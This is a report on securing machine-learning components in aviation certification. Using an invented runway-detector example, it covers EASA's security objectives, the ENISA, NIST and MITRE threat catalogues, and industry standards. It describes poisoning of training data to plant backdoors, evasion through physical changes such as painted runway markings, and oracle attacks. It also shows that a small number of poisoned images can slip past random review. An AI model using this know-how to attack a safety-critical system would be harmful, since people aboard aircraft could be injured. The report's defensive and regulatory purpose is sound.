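# Security guidance for machine-learning systems in safety-critical domains: threats, controls and certification evidence

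## Background: machine learning, security and certification

Machine learning produces software without anyone writing out the rules it follows. Engineers collect examples of a task, and an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the examples. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write good rules, such as finding an object in a picture. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices therefore want to use it in products whose failure can injure people. An authority must approve many of these products before they enter service.

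Security guidance for machine learning describes how someone could attack a model, or the process that produced it, and what its makers can do about that. Most of this guidance was written without products that need approval in mind. In civil aviation, it has begun to inform certification work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has incorporated into its own guidance a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on securing machine learning.

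### From images to an installed model

An invented runway detector serves as an example. A forward-facing camera on an aircraft sends images to a neural network, which is a model made of many layers of simple numerical units. During an approach, the network marks the runway on a cockpit display. Its output is only advisory, and the pilots still look out of the window, make the decisions and fly the aircraft. The developer trained the network on 200,000 labelled images and froze it before installation, so it does not learn in flight. The numbers are also invented, but the example resembles a real research system, the airport-sign reader that Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) describe in *Runway Sign Classifier*.

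The machine-learning pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to running and updating the model. It starts with deciding which images to collect, which depends on where the product has to work. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), EASA asks the developer to write those conditions down as an operational design domain, a list of parameters with their ranges. For their sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues listed three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. They took their pictures from flight simulators, which is cheaper than flying with a camera but makes the simulators part of the pipeline.

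A person or a tool then labels each image with the correct answer, in this case the outline of the runway. The developer also keeps two sets of labelled images separate from the training set, a validation set for checking progress and a test set for the final evaluation.

*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the training loop. The network processes a batch of images, and a formula called the loss measures how far its answers are from the labels. An optimiser calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error and moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. After each epoch, the developer runs the network on the validation images to check whether it is memorising the training examples without getting better at new ones. When training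 ends, the developer measures the network's performance on the test set.

A neural network that runs on a workstation may be too large for an aircraft computer, so developers convert it to a smaller form. Pruning removes connections that contribute little, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer than the 32 bits normally used in training. Either can change the network's outputs, so EASA wants developers to measure performance both before and after conversion.

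The developer then freezes the model. In operation, the camera feeds it unlabelled images, some of which may fall outside the design domain, and other software has to detect those. Detection is fairly simple when the inputs are a few sensor readings and much harder when they are images. The developer can retrain the model on new images, but Bello and colleagues point out that any change after freezing reopens the entire qualification process.

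### Accidents and attackers

Safety work deals with harm from faults and conditions, such as a cracked lens, low sun or a programming mistake, while security work deals with intentional harm. The result on the display may be the same in both cases, such as a box drawn around a taxiway, but an attacker can study the detector beforehand and choose the input.

This matters for the numbers that safety engineers use. A frozen network is deterministic, in that the same image always produces the same answer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains how one can nevertheless give it a failure probability. Let e(x) be 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let p(x) be how often x turns up in service. Then

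probability of failure = Σ e(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The only random element in this formula is p(x), the frequency with which each input occurs without an attacker. An attacker chooses the input, so p(x) no longer applies. The risk then depends on the largest value of e(x) among the inputs the attacker can put in front of the camera. If any of these inputs fools the network, that value is 1, however rarely the input occurs naturally.

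Pai's worked example shows how large the gap can be between the failure rate calculated for independent misses and the rate under attack. A network looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxies. It receives 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, and Pai derives from this a requirement that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of single images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images, and so not confirming it, is about 5 in 100,000, which is well within the target. The chance of missing it in all 12 is one in a trillion. But if someone alters the sign so that the network never recognises it, the network misses it in all 12 images every time an aircraft passes.

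Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption fails even without an attacker. Successive images of one sign look alike, so a network that misses the first will tend to miss the second. Pai argues that the assumption serves only to set the requirement, and that whoever verifies the system must use realistic sequences. That seems fair for accidental failures, but it does not help with attacks. Pai's assumptions also exclude adversarial changes introduced while the system prepares the images for the network.

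Testing on more samples does not show how often a model will fail under attack. Pai calculates that with about 26,400 independent samples, the error measured in a test would be within 1.2 percentage points of the true error, except with a probability of one in a thousand. But the true error is an average over the input distribution p(x). Ten times as many samples would make the estimate more precise without reducing the attacker's options. EASA also warns that such error figures are averages and asks applicants to take this into account.

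Pai suggests extending the formula by counting abnormal inputs as part of the design domain and giving them their own share of the error, according to how often they cause failures. This could work for a dirty lens, because someone can find out how often lenses get dirty. It is hard to assign a frequency to an attacker, who may do nothing for ten years and then strike on the day a weakness becomes public. The risk to an aircraft is still below 1, because the attacker has to find a bad input and get it in front of the camera, and the pilots have to miss the error. The chances of these events depend on access, skill and crew procedure, which a count of test errors does not measure.

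### What certification asks for

Certification is the process by which an authority establishes that a product meets the rules before it enters service. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must show with evidence that it has met each requirement, and the authority judges that evidence. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French industrial researchers, describes a layered system for large aeroplanes. The top layer consists of broad legal requirements, for example on the safety of any system on board. The layer below consists of detailed industry standards that the authority recognises as a means of compliance, or accepted method of meeting the requirement.

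The amount of certification evidence required depends on what happens if the product fails. Engineers list the product's functions, assess how the loss or malfunction of each would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and rate the worst credible effect. The rating sets a development assurance level, from E (least demanding) to A (most demanding). Dmitriev and colleagues considered three versions of their sign reader, and the level rises with the authority given to the system.

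| Worst effect of a failure | Development assurance level | Version of the sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Supports fully autonomous taxiing (A or B, depending on the aircraft) |
| Hazardous | B | As above |
| Major | C | Triggers a cockpit warning or automatic braking |
| Minor | D | Shows signs to the pilot, who stays in control |
| No safety effect | E | None |

Different safety assessments can rate the same function differently. Pai's sign detector also raises a warning, but its safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor because the pilots are already looking for the signs themselves. The same reasoning would probably support level D for the runway detector, but an approach leaves less room for error than taxiing, and only a hazard assessment of the actual installation could settle the level.

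For hardware, the severity rating also sets a maximum failure rate. A minor failure may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average, and the limits are stricter for more severe failures. Software does not wear out, and as Pai notes, the standards deliberately avoid discussing its probability of failure. They instead call for a rigorous development process, on the theory that it will find and remove mistakes.

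The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It consists largely of objectives, which state what the applicant must show. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists several from one stage of a project, such as that high-level requirements are verifiable and traceable to system requirements, and that algorithms are accurate. The applicant needs evidence for every objective it claims. Traceability and structural coverage are especially important kinds of evidence, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). Traceability is an unbroken set of links between requirements, code and tests. Structural coverage is a measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised.

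### Where learned behaviour does not fit

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a line of code to the requirement behind it. The runway detector's code is nearly all generic arithmetic, and no line of it describes a runway. Its behaviour comes from weights that were learned in training, not written by an engineer. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the training process and the weights have replaced the source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

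Structural coverage is also less informative. Processing one image runs almost every line of the program, so a tester could quickly reach full coverage and learn almost nothing about how well the detector works in fog.

Pai's point about identical inputs holds for a frozen model, so repeating a test gives the same answer. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* therefore seems wrong about frozen models when it argues that a machine-learning system's output is non-deterministic by design and that engineers cannot verify the system by repeating a test. It is uncertain, however, whether a correct answer on one image tells you anything about the next. The same paper quotes a better description from a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, in which the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

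Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets as if they were high-level requirements, because the data define what the system does, and they tag the image files so that each one links to a written data requirement. This restores the trace from requirement to data, but the step from data to weights remains as opaque as before. EASA's approach is learning assurance, which means planned and documented work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The work follows a W-shaped sequence that EASA first identified in a joint project in 2020. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the first V as designing and validating the model, and the second as implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware. ED-324, an industry standard built on the same idea, had a target date of December 2026 when *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*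 appeared in June.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that researchers have so far reconciled selected learned systems with the conventional process only up to level C, and that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. For models trained on labelled data, EASA sets the same limit and will at first accept no learned component that contains items at level A or B.

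Even for level C, Dmitriev and colleagues needed two networks running side by side, with different designs, training data, programming languages and developers, and a monitor that suppresses the output when the two disagree. Their work is a case study, and no authority has certified the system based on it. Their argument assumes that the two networks make different mistakes. This is plausible for accidental errors, but an attacker has reason to look for an input that fools both.

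This kind of gap is common in the safety literature. Delseny and colleagues discuss the obstacles to certifying machine learning at length but leave cybersecurity out of their scope. Machine learning gives an attacker targets that ordinary software lacks. To change what a conventional program does, an attacker has to change its code or the tools that build it, and reviewers know where to look. An attacker could change what the runway detector does without changing its code, by altering a few hundred of the 200,000 training pictures. Tampering with training data or a ready-made component in this way is called poisoning. It can leave a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the image.

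Attackers can also target the frozen model. They may change what the camera sees so that the model's output is wrong, which is called evasion. They may also send the model many inputs and study its outputs to learn how it works or what data it was trained on, which ENISA calls an oracle attack. Neither attack requires access to the source code, and the attacker may never touch the aircraft's software.

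## Establishing what the aviation authority will require

An applicant seeking approval for the runway detector has to find out early what the authority will ask about poisoning, evasion and oracle attacks, because some answers depend on records that the developer can only make while collecting the images and training the network. In Europe the questions are fairly clear, but whether they bind an applicant depends on the project. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case, and its plans for AI contain much less about attacks.

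### EASA's three security objectives

The most specific demands are in Issue 2 of the concept paper on machine learning, which EASA published in March 2024. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. The runway detector only marks a display, so it belongs to Level 1. Three of the objectives deal with information security:

- IS-01: for each AI-based system or subsystem and its data sets, the applicant identifies the security risks that could affect safety, including threats that machine learning introduces.
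- IS-02: the applicant documents how it will reduce those risks.
- IS-03: the applicant validates the controls and verifies that they bring the risks down to an acceptable level.

IS-01 applies to data sets as well as systems, so the 200,000 training images are in scope even though they are not carried on the aircraft. The objective covers only risks that affect safety. A competitor who copies the network's weights harms only the developer, but EASA warns that attackers can use what they learn about a model to design a more harmful attack. The analysis should therefore include copying as a possible step towards evasion.

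For IS-01 and IS-02, EASA also describes an anticipated means of compliance, a method it expects to accept but has not formally adopted. Both methods rely heavily on ENISA's 2021 report, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. Under IS-01, EASA suggests that applicants use ENISA's table of threats and consider evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. Under IS-02, it refers applicants to the controls ENISA lists as specific to machine learning and expects them to add these to the ordinary security controls already in place.

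EASA notes that some of ENISA's controls appear to match its learning assurance objectives. That should save some work, since a record of where each image came from serves both purposes. But learning assurance is designed to catch mistakes, and a check that does this well can still be poor at finding sabotage. If an attacker has altered 300 of the detector's 200,000 training images, a reviewer who inspects 500 at random has a 47% chance of seeing none of the altered ones. A reviewer who does see one may take it for an annotator's error.

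EASA's description of evasion also seems too narrow. It refers to small perturbations of the input that cause a large change in the output, which fits a few altered pixels. Painting runway markings on a field beside the airport changes the input a lot, but it may also make the detector put its box in the wrong place. It is unclear whether the existing aircraft security rules cover this attack, because EASA explains them in terms of "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" with aircraft or ground systems, and paint is not obviously electronic. The wording of IS-01 is broad enough to include the painted field, and leaving it out would be unwise.

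To satisfy IS-03, the applicant needs a combination of analysis, security-oriented robustness testing and reviews, normally as part of verification steps the developer already performs. EASA describes no anticipated means of compliance for this objective but gives two examples. The applicant could use STRIP, a technique for detecting backdoors, before the model enters service, and could test the model with adversarial inputs as a check against evasion. EASA sets no pass mark for either and leaves the acceptable level of risk to the product's certification rules.

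### Why the system has to fail safely

EASA also calls for machine-learning systems to be designed to be resilient and to fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. It reasons that machine-learning security is still a subject of research and that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, so the protection of these systems may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

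"Faster degradation" doesn't quite follow from "no proven protection", because an unproven control can still work for years. The conclusion still seems right, because an aircraft may fly for decades and nobody can test a control against attacks that don't exist yet. If the applicant cannot show that the control will keep working, it has to limit what happens when the control fails.

This is difficult for the runway detector. When a computer crashes, the failure is obvious and other equipment can react, but a network under a successful evasion attack keeps producing high-confidence boxes in the wrong place. To remove the box and warn the pilots, the system would need another source of information that the same attacker cannot falsify, such as the aircraft's position and a map of the airport.

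The applicant also cannot use a safe architecture to avoid the security analysis. EASA accepts extra protective measures around a model when an applicant can only partly meet the explainability or learning assurance objectives, but it says these measures are not meant to compensate for gaps in the safety assessment or information security. A monitor that catches wrong outputs can therefore be one of the controls under IS-02, but the applicant still has to identify the threats and show that the monitor works against them.

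### How guidance becomes binding

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that the information in it does not guarantee approval. The paper is not law, but its objectives become binding when EASA writes them into an individual project. EASA can do this through a Certification Review Item, which records how a particular issue will be handled in that project, or through a special condition, which adds a requirement for a novel feature that existing rules don't adequately cover.

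EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), numbered SC-AI-01, is such a special condition. EASA issued it after applicants proposed putting neural networks into systems they wanted certified. Its very short operative text requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of the concept paper's first issue, and to plan the development accordingly. That chapter already included a section on information security, so the condition covers security.

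EASA's condition brings in security objectives almost incidentally. EASA justified the condition by saying that the rules for small aeroplanes were inadequate on explainability and ethics, and it did not mention security as a gap. The advisory material it lists includes standards for developing systems, software and hardware, but none for aircraft security. An applicant who read the reasons but skipped the chapter they lead to could easily miss the security objectives.

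SC-AI-01 refers to Issue 1, so the Issue 2 wording of IS-01 to IS-03 applies only if EASA refers to Issue 2 in the project's own documents. *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, from the aviation news service CAPA, mentions that EASA has been working on updated special conditions for large aeroplanes. An applicant should get EASA's choice of issue in writing before training starts.

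### The AI Act reaches aviation indirectly

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. The article lists poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

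These duties do not apply directly to aircraft manufacturers. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. When the European Commission makes rules under that law for AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 15. Evidence of conformity with Article 15 would therefore not in itself show compliance with any aviation requirement. Neither would evidence of conformity with the general standards that will support the Act, such as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft set of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems.

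EASA has begun to translate the Act into aviation terms. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, match the agency's ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Article 15 pairs most naturally with the three security (IS) objectives, which match it well but not completely. IS-01 covers confidentiality only where a leak could affect safety, a limit that Article 15 does not have. The IS objectives also focus on development, whereas Article 15 includes responding to attacks. Part of that difference is covered by Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations, which according to EASA became applicable in October 2025 and February 2026.

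### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is drafting the aviation rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. In the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency takes Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis. It plans a general framework with its own accepted means of compliance, followed by changes to the regulations for individual fields such as airworthiness, air operations and air traffic management. It also intends to amend Part-IS.

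EASA published the first result, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It is a draft for public comment and is not binding. EASA says it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency's focus areas are AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

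Security is missing from that list, but this is weak evidence that the specifications leave it out. Issue 2 puts the security and ethics objectives in the same group, called trustworthiness analysis. A response to Section 2 that ignored Article 15 would also be incomplete. IS-01 to IS-03 will probably return in some form, but their wording may well change, so an applicant should work from the text of the proposal rather than from summaries of it.

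*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary by 120magl, an independent website for drone operators, reports that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 but exclude systems that could fail catastrophically or that keep learning in service. Applicants rate each hazard by severity and by likelihood per operating hour, with "extremely improbable" meaning less than once in a billion hours.

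Attacks have no known hourly rate, so a scale like this would need changes before anyone applied it to them. Issue 2 has a separate scheme for adjusting the security objectives to risk, and the final rules will need something similar.

The rules are not final. The comment period on the notice closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA's responses were still pending. It also reported that the second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, was still to come. Until EASA adopts a final text, its AI objectives will continue to bind applicants through special conditions and review items.

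### Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new edition adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge; and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA's announcement describes these additions but does not mention the security objectives, so it is unclear whether they have changed. Anyone planning to use the new edition should compare its security section with that of Issue 2 line by line. Any change would have limited effect for now, because the edition is still a proposal. The terms of reference for the rulemaking task also name Issue 2 as its basis, so new wording would not automatically become part of the rules.

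The additions make little difference to the runway detector, which is a Level 1 system trained on labelled images, but they matter more for an aircraft without a pilot. An attack on the detector can do harm only if the pilots fail to notice that the box is wrong. At Level 3 there may be nobody to notice, in which case the equipment alone must ensure that it fails safely.

EASA now gives security a modest place when it presents its work to other regulators. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) arranged its framework under four themes: AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics. It lists cybersecurity among the evidence that an authority should consider. The questions it suggests authorities put to applicants cover the detection of cyber threats after deployment, the protection of datasets, and robustness, but not inputs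 that someone has chosen deliberately. An assessor who worked only from these questions could approve the runway detector's test results without asking about evasion.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA started examining machine learning in about 2021 or 2022, a few years after EASA. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the FAA's strategy as "bottom-up" and EASA's as "top-down". The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, and have an interest in avoiding duplicate certification.

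The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) is a strategy and contains no detailed certification rules. It has seven guiding principles, none of which is about security. The FAA wants to use existing aviation safety processes except where they are clearly insufficient, and to begin with applications whose failure would have little effect. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and will approve learned systems first. It also insists that responsibility lies with designers and developers, not with the AI.

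In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), engineers from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman noted that the draft roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity. Learned systems must still meet the security requirements that apply to aircraft in general. The association explained that the FAA was then imposing these through special conditions that match CS 25.1319, EASA's security rule for large aeroplanes. The roadmap does not specify what those requirements mean for training data and learned weights.

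An applicant in the United States settles such questions in an issue paper, in which the FAA and the company record a means of compliance for something new. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one for a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a function at development assurance level D. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the data and the training process, and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper but did not reduce the assurance required for the network, even though it was only one part of the software.

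This description of the evidence does not mention attacks. That may be defensible for a cruise-altitude function, whose inputs presumably come from the aircraft's own systems, but it is a poor precedent for a camera, because outsiders can change the scene it records.

The FAA has also told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence about. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six: precision, behaviour inside and outside the design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity, and completeness of the data. Sensitivity, the change in output that follows a disturbance of the input, is the property most closely related to evasion. An applicant could use it to report the worst change testers could provoke as well as a typical one. Expected error is of little use for assessing evasion because it is an average over natural inputs.

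### The joint standard and its missing attackers

Both authorities hope to recognise an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C for software. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe (working group WG-114) and SAE in the United States (committee G-34), are writing it jointly.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an unfinished draft that adds a layer of work between developing the whole system and developing its software and hardware. In this layer, the developer sets requirements for the learned component, manages the data, designs and trains the model, and then validates and verifies the results. The existing software and hardware standards remain unchanged. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Publication was due in mid-2026 when the paper was written, but the target has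 since moved to December.

None of the processes they describe deals with attackers, and neither do any of the concerns they cite from the committee's 2021 preparatory report, which range from insufficient training data to unintended behaviour and poor explainability. The published standard may differ from the draft.

EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking, while the FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. Evidence from both is useful for security. Testing a finished model is the only way to find out how it reacts to a hostile image, but a test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know. The best defence against such a backdoor may be evidence about who had access to the data during development.

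### The manufacturers' objection

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association complained that the standards committees were writing protections against unintentional errors but were not considering deliberate attacks. It called on SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114 to include security guidance in the first edition of their standard.

The association argues that regulators grant approval only on evidence that an application is free of vulnerabilities that affect safety. It says existing security standards may help to protect the software on the aircraft, but do not cover attacks that distort a model through its training data or development environment. Without new guidance, an applicant may therefore have no way to produce the evidence, and the authority then cannot approve the product. The companies involved had a commercial reason to press the point, since they want to sell such products,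 but this does not weaken the argument.

The association's claim that current guidance offered no protection against data poisoning was too sweeping. It was fair of the industry standards, but EASA's first concept paper already had a section on information security, and SC-AI-01 had made the paper's objectives binding for some projects. A month after the association published its objection, EASA issued the second edition, which names poisoning. The table compares the gaps the association identified with the content of that edition.

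| Gap according to the Aerospace Industries Association | What EASA's Issue 2 contains | What an applicant still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Poisoning, under IS-01 | An agreed way to show that data are free of it |
| Tampering with the training environment | Design and production processes as a source of risk, with a reference to Part-IS | A link between the company's general security and the evidence for one model |
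| Extraction of a deployed model | Oracle attacks, as a possible step towards extraction | A criterion for when extraction endangers safety |
| Conditions that keep the system from using the model at all | No specific mention under IS-01 | A recognised description of the threat |
| Ground applications, such as air traffic tools | The suggestion to borrow principles from AMC 20-42, the guidance on aircraft security risks | A security standard for ground software |

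EASA has therefore answered much of the objection in its objectives. An applicant in Europe knows that it must deal with poisoning. The association's main request was for a standard that sets how much evidence is enough, and applicants do not have one.

The committee could reasonably leave protection against attackers to the security standards, just as ED-324 leaves software to the software standard. Aviation already has specialists in security standards, in a separate joint group called WG-72 in Europe and SC-216 in the United States. EASA names that group's work, alongside that of WG-114 and G-34, as a possible source of further means of compliance.

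This division of labour works only if the security group takes responsibility for securing the training data. Its existing standards cover threats to an aircraft or one of its systems, but an attacker can poison the data on a developer's server, or at a company that sells labelled images, years before there is an aircraft system to assess. If each committee leaves poisoning to the other, the association's objection will remain valid after ED-324 is published.

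### Approvals so far

Applicants still have no public example of an approval under EASA's guidance to copy. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA was already applying its concept papers to several certification projects and that the first formal approvals were likely by the end of 2025. CAPA later quoted Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, as saying that an AI-based system for detecting other air traffic might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

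There seems to be no public confirmation of that approval. The recent AI work that EASA listed in its September 2026 paper includes only guidance, a rule proposal, research and a survey on ethics. An approval may have gone unannounced, or the project may be late.

The American case is formally further along. The FAA's approved issue paper for the cruise-altitude function settles how a company can show compliance, and it applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that any unit containing the network has received its own approval.

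The traffic detector would be the more useful precedent for the runway detector, because a system that looks for aircraft through a camera is open to much the same attacks as one that looks for runways. Waller lists visual traffic detection among EASA's computer vision applications. Even after an approval, other applicants might learn little about how the company satisfied IS-03, since describing the tests a system passed would also help an attacker work out what was not tested.

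## Choosing published guidance and listing the threats

The developer of the runway detector has no approved system to copy, so it has to draw up its own threat list to meet EASA's objective IS-01. ENISA's threat table, which EASA suggests for this, is a sensible start, but it dates from December 2021, and ENISA wrote it for all industries. Other bodies have since published catalogues, guidelines and standards. These help a lot with completing the list, but much less with showing that a control is good enough.

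### How ENISA built its threat table

ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is essentially a literature review with expert comment. ENISA collected more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security, and used its own 2020 survey of threats to AI as the first draft of its list of threats. It then consulted a working group. The report's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists several organisations in the group, including Europol, the European Defence Agency and the standards body ETSI, but no civil aviation regulator.

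A review like this can show which attacks researchers had described by 2021, but not how often the attacks happen or how well a defence works. ENISA admits that the controls specific to machine learning are "not validated in depth". An applicant can therefore cite the report to show that it considered the known kinds of attack, but not that a control works.

ENISA lists six main threats and seven narrower ones within them. The main threats are evasion, poisoning, oracle attacks, disclosure of the model or its data, compromise of a component or development tool, and failure or malfunction of the application. The last of these includes human error, unreported security incidents, and denial of service, for instance through a "sponge example", an input designed to take as long as possible to process.

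ENISA marks where each threat is likely to occur among ten pipeline stages, from data collection to monitoring. It marks evasion and oracle attacks only at monitoring, when the model is in use, and disclosure and compromised components at all ten stages. For the six main threats, it marks 32 of the 60 possible combinations of threat and stage, and an applicant could turn those 32 into questions about its project. Some of the 28 unmarked combinations are also worth checking.

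Poisoning, for example, has no mark at testing or evaluation, even though an applicant's case for approval depends heavily on test results. Someone who has weakened the runway detector for one type of approach could also remove the images of that approach from the test set, and the results would not show the weakness. The missing mark makes sense if poisoning means changing what the model learns, because the model learns nothing from the test set.

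ENISA's life cycle also has no separate stage for two steps in the detector's pipeline, and the applicant should add both. The first is the creation of data, which ENISA treats as external to the life cycle, although someone could set up a misleading scene while the developer is taking pictures. The second is converting the trained network to run on the aircraft computer. ENISA's analysis excludes attacks on supporting infrastructure, such as the servers used for training, so an ordinary security assessment has to cover them.

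### From weaknesses to controls

ENISA links each threat to the vulnerabilities that make it possible, and each vulnerability to one or more controls. It lists six vulnerabilities for evasion, including a lack of detection for abnormal inputs and the use of a widely known model that an attacker can study. Poor management of access rights appears under oracle attacks, poisoning, disclosure, compromised components and human error, so tightening access to the training server helps against several threats.

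The mapping contains errors, and an applicant who copies it into a certification document will copy them too. ENISA's main table lists one evasion vulnerability twice. The annex that adds the controls has a different vulnerability in place of the duplicate, but it also lists a vulnerability in the controls column. The annex is the better version to work from, though someone should check it line by line.

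The 37 controls fall into three groups:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | Give each person only the access they need; include machine learning in incident response |
| Technical | 10 | Check components for vulnerabilities; assess data sources; remove suspicious training samples |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | Train on adversarial examples; check the finished model for poisoning; reveal less about the model |

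Aviation applicants should go through all 37 controls, even though EASA refers them only to the last group for IS-02. EASA assumes that ordinary controls are already in place, but ENISA's technical group includes checking data sources and cleaning the training set. These are among the most important controls against poisoning, and an aircraft manufacturer's existing security programme probably doesn't include checking runway images for suspicious examples.

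Few of the controls are specific enough to test. For example, ENISA recommends making sure the model is "sufficiently resilient" to its environment but does not say how much resilience is sufficient. It also warns that controls often reduce performance and that adaptive attackers may bypass some of them. In 2021 it found that standard benchmarks for comparing defences were lacking, and it called for them.

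### Newer catalogues of attacks

An applicant can take definitions from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 100-2. The report separates attacks on predictive models, such as the runway detector, from attacks on generative models, which produce text or images. It also classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is useful because an "evasion" attacker may have the network's weights or may never have seen the network, and a test against one of these attackers may be weak evidence of resistance to the other.

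Vassilev and colleagues intend their terms as a common language for later standards and practice guides. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev points out its new index, which lets other documents refer to a single attack or mitigation. An applicant could put the index number beside each entry in its threat list so the assessor knows exactly which attack each entry refers to.

The most detailed catalogue is *ATLAS* (2026), a public database that describes how attacks proceed. It is run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The July 2026 version lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points, such as reconnaissance or gaining access. Under each tactic, it lists techniques, which are ways of achieving that aim.

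MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it concerns: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (software that acts on its own) or enterprise (an organisation's ordinary computer systems and operations). The runway detector is predictive AI, but filtering the database by that label would remove Physical Countermeasures, one of the most relevant techniques for a camera. It covers printed patterns, decoys, and laser pointers aimed at sensors, but its only label is "enterprise".

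Since September 2025, MITRE has also labelled each technique by maturity. A "feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting, a "demonstrated" one has been shown by testers to work on realistic systems, and a "realized" one has been used by attackers in real incidents (*Updates*, 2025).

ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE (2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that the database now has a new release every month. An aircraft project lasts for years, so the applicant has to settle on one version for its analysis, record the version number, and decide when to check later releases. Otherwise the assessor and the applicant may work from different lists.

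The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, publishes shorter lists of ten risks each. Its 2023 draft list for machine learning in general overlaps heavily with ENISA's table. Its separate lists for applications built on large language models and for AI agents may be useful for checking the developer's own tools, but most of their entries do not apply to a network that receives only pictures.

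### Guidelines and standards

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023 with its American counterpart CISA and agencies from other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Their advice on good practice is useful for organising a project but too general to show that a particular model resists an attack.

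ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems under 13 principles. An assessor can check many of the requirements, such as whether the developer tested security before release. This makes the standard a stronger basis for evidence than general advice, but a developer can run the test and still have a weak model.

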